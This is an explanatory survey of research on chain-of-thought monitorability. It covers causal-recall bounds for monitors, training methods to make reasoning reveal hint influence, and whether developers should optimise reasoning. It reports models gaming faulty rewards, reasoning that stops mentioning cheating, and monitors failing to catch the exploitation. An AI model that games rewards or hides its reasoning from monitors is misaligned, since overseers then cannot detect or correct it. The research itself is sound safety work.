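Many tests of monitors add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the model. Some models would have given the hinted answer anyway, so counting every detection can make a monitor look better than it is. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *causal recall* as the monitor's detection rate on outcomes that would not have occurred without the hint.

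Let p₁ be the rate of the target outcome with the hint, p₀ the rate without it, and d the share of target outcomes with the hint that the monitor flags. If p₁ is greater than p₀, the hint caused at least a share R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of those outcomes, and

max{0, (d + R − 1)/R} ≤ causal recall ≤ min{1, d/R}

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, and the monitor flags 48 of those 80 answers (60%). The hint caused at least 60 of the 80 answers, so R is 0.75. If all 48 flagged answers are among those 60, causal recall is 48/60 = 0.80. If the monitor instead flagged all 20 of the others, only 28 of its flags are among the 60, and causal recall is 28/60 ≈ 0.47. More runs wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe what the model would have done in the same run without the hint. The range shrinks to a single value only if the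 model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

OpenAI researchers introduced the upper limit as a measure in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Because it is an upper limit, it may overstate how well the monitor performs. Fu and colleagues report that an OpenAI team independently derived equivalent bounds at about the same time.

They then trained models to make the influence of added information easier to find. The training prompts added evidence, suggested answers, pressure to answer wrongly or incentives to deceive. The researchers tried three methods:

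- *Learning from a prompted copy.* A copy of the model gets extra instructions to explain how the added information affected its decision. The model then trains on the copy's responses without seeing those instructions.
- *Learning from a copy's corrections.* The model writes its own reasoning, and the copy with the extra instructions supplies better probabilities for each token.
- *Reinforcement learning.* One judge checks whether the answer matches the target outcome, and another reads the reasoning and decides whether it attributes that outcome to the added information.

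The third method uses these rewards:

| | Reasoning attributes the target outcome to the added information | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Like the correct-verdict reward, this one penalises reasoning that doesn't match the behaviour, but it also rewards the behaviour itself. On a prompt with an incentive to deceive, a model scores 4 for deceiving and explaining why, but 0 for answering honestly with matching reasoning. A developer would need another reward to make honesty score higher.

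Fu and colleagues tested each method on three models with three monitors, which makes 27 combinations. Their score multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the share of non-target outcomes that it leaves unflagged. The score rose in all 27 combinations when the detection rate was the upper limit on causal recall, and in 26 when it was the lower limit. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points out of 100. On one task, the score rose by 12 points with the upper limit but fell by six with the lower limit, so a developer who reported only the usual measure would have called a possible decline an improvement. The training covered only influences from the prompt, and the researchers did not test models trying to evade the monitor.

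### Should developers optimise the reasoning at all?

Baker and colleagues advise developers to avoid strong optimisation of the reasoning, even if this means using a slightly less capable model or paying for longer reasoning. They call this a *monitorability tax*. In their experiments, though, a small amount of training for clean verdicts from the monitor produced more genuine solutions without more cheating. It is hard to know when to stop such training, because when the monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped cheating or merely stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues could tell when the reasoning had become misleading only because they had built tasks on which a simple program could detect cheating, and most developers have no such measure.

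The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that developers, where appropriate, avoid training a model's reasoning for any purpose except improving its outputs and actions.

The argument for deliberate training is that reasoning doesn't stay monitorable when left alone. Training on outputs shapes the reasoning only as a means to reward, so nothing preserves details that only a monitor would need. Yan and Hewitt (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on three tasks with faulty output rewards and no reward for the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the models were rewarded for exceeding it. They still reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times as long. Across all the tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that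 exploited the reward.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Baker and colleagues suggest that training might one day include indirect measures of whether reasoning is informative or legible, which is roughly what mutual-information training does. Korbak and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They also warn that an unconditional commitment to protect reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. Anwar and colleagues keep the monitor out of the reward so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

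### Which rewards do the damage

Yan and Hewitt cite earlier 2026 work in which reasoning became obscure when the reward for reasoning conflicted with the reward for outputs. A reward for numbered steps doesn't conflict with the output reward, because a model can set out any plan in numbered steps, including a plan to cheat. A reward for sound deductions usually helps the model reach correct outputs. But a penalty for mentioning cheating does conflict with the output reward when the tests can be cheated, because the model is penalized if it truthfully describes the plan that earns the most output reward.

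So before rewarding the reasoning, a developer can ask whether a model could truthfully describe the behaviour that earns it the most reward and still collect the full reward. It could with the correct-verdict and informative-reasoning rewards, but not with a clean-verdict reward if cheating raises the output reward. A clean-verdict reward might therefore be harmless on a task where cheating is impossible, but a developer who was sure of that would have little need for a monitor that looks for cheating.

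If the output reward is sound, leaving the reasoning alone may be enough, and ordinary training can make the reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers and measured how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores typically rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, and then levelled off or changed little. Varied data and practice in following instructions helped most. Higher task accuracy didn't reliably bring higher monitorability, so more capable models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on the company's standard tests.

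Deliberate training is more useful when the output reward is faulty and the developer can't find the fault. Yan and Hewitt asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour, based on examples of outputs and their rewards. They then trained a new model from the start, with this description in the prompt for half of its attempts, so that it learned to mention the real objective even when the prompt didn't. Detection rose from 18% to 85%. The models still exploited the reward in 79% of cases, compared with 87% before, so this method mainly exposes the problem. It also caused false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on a task that involved comparing two responses.

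Keeping optimisation off the reasoning is also hard in practice. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Anthropic accidentally applied optimisation to the reasoning in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, though its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research welcomes the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and notes that OpenAI revised its account to address the reviewers' most important criticisms. Any developer can make the same mistake, so all of them need a way to measure its effects. OpenAI has released most of its test datasets and the code for its main measure, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.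 Other developers can use these to compare their models before and after such an accident.
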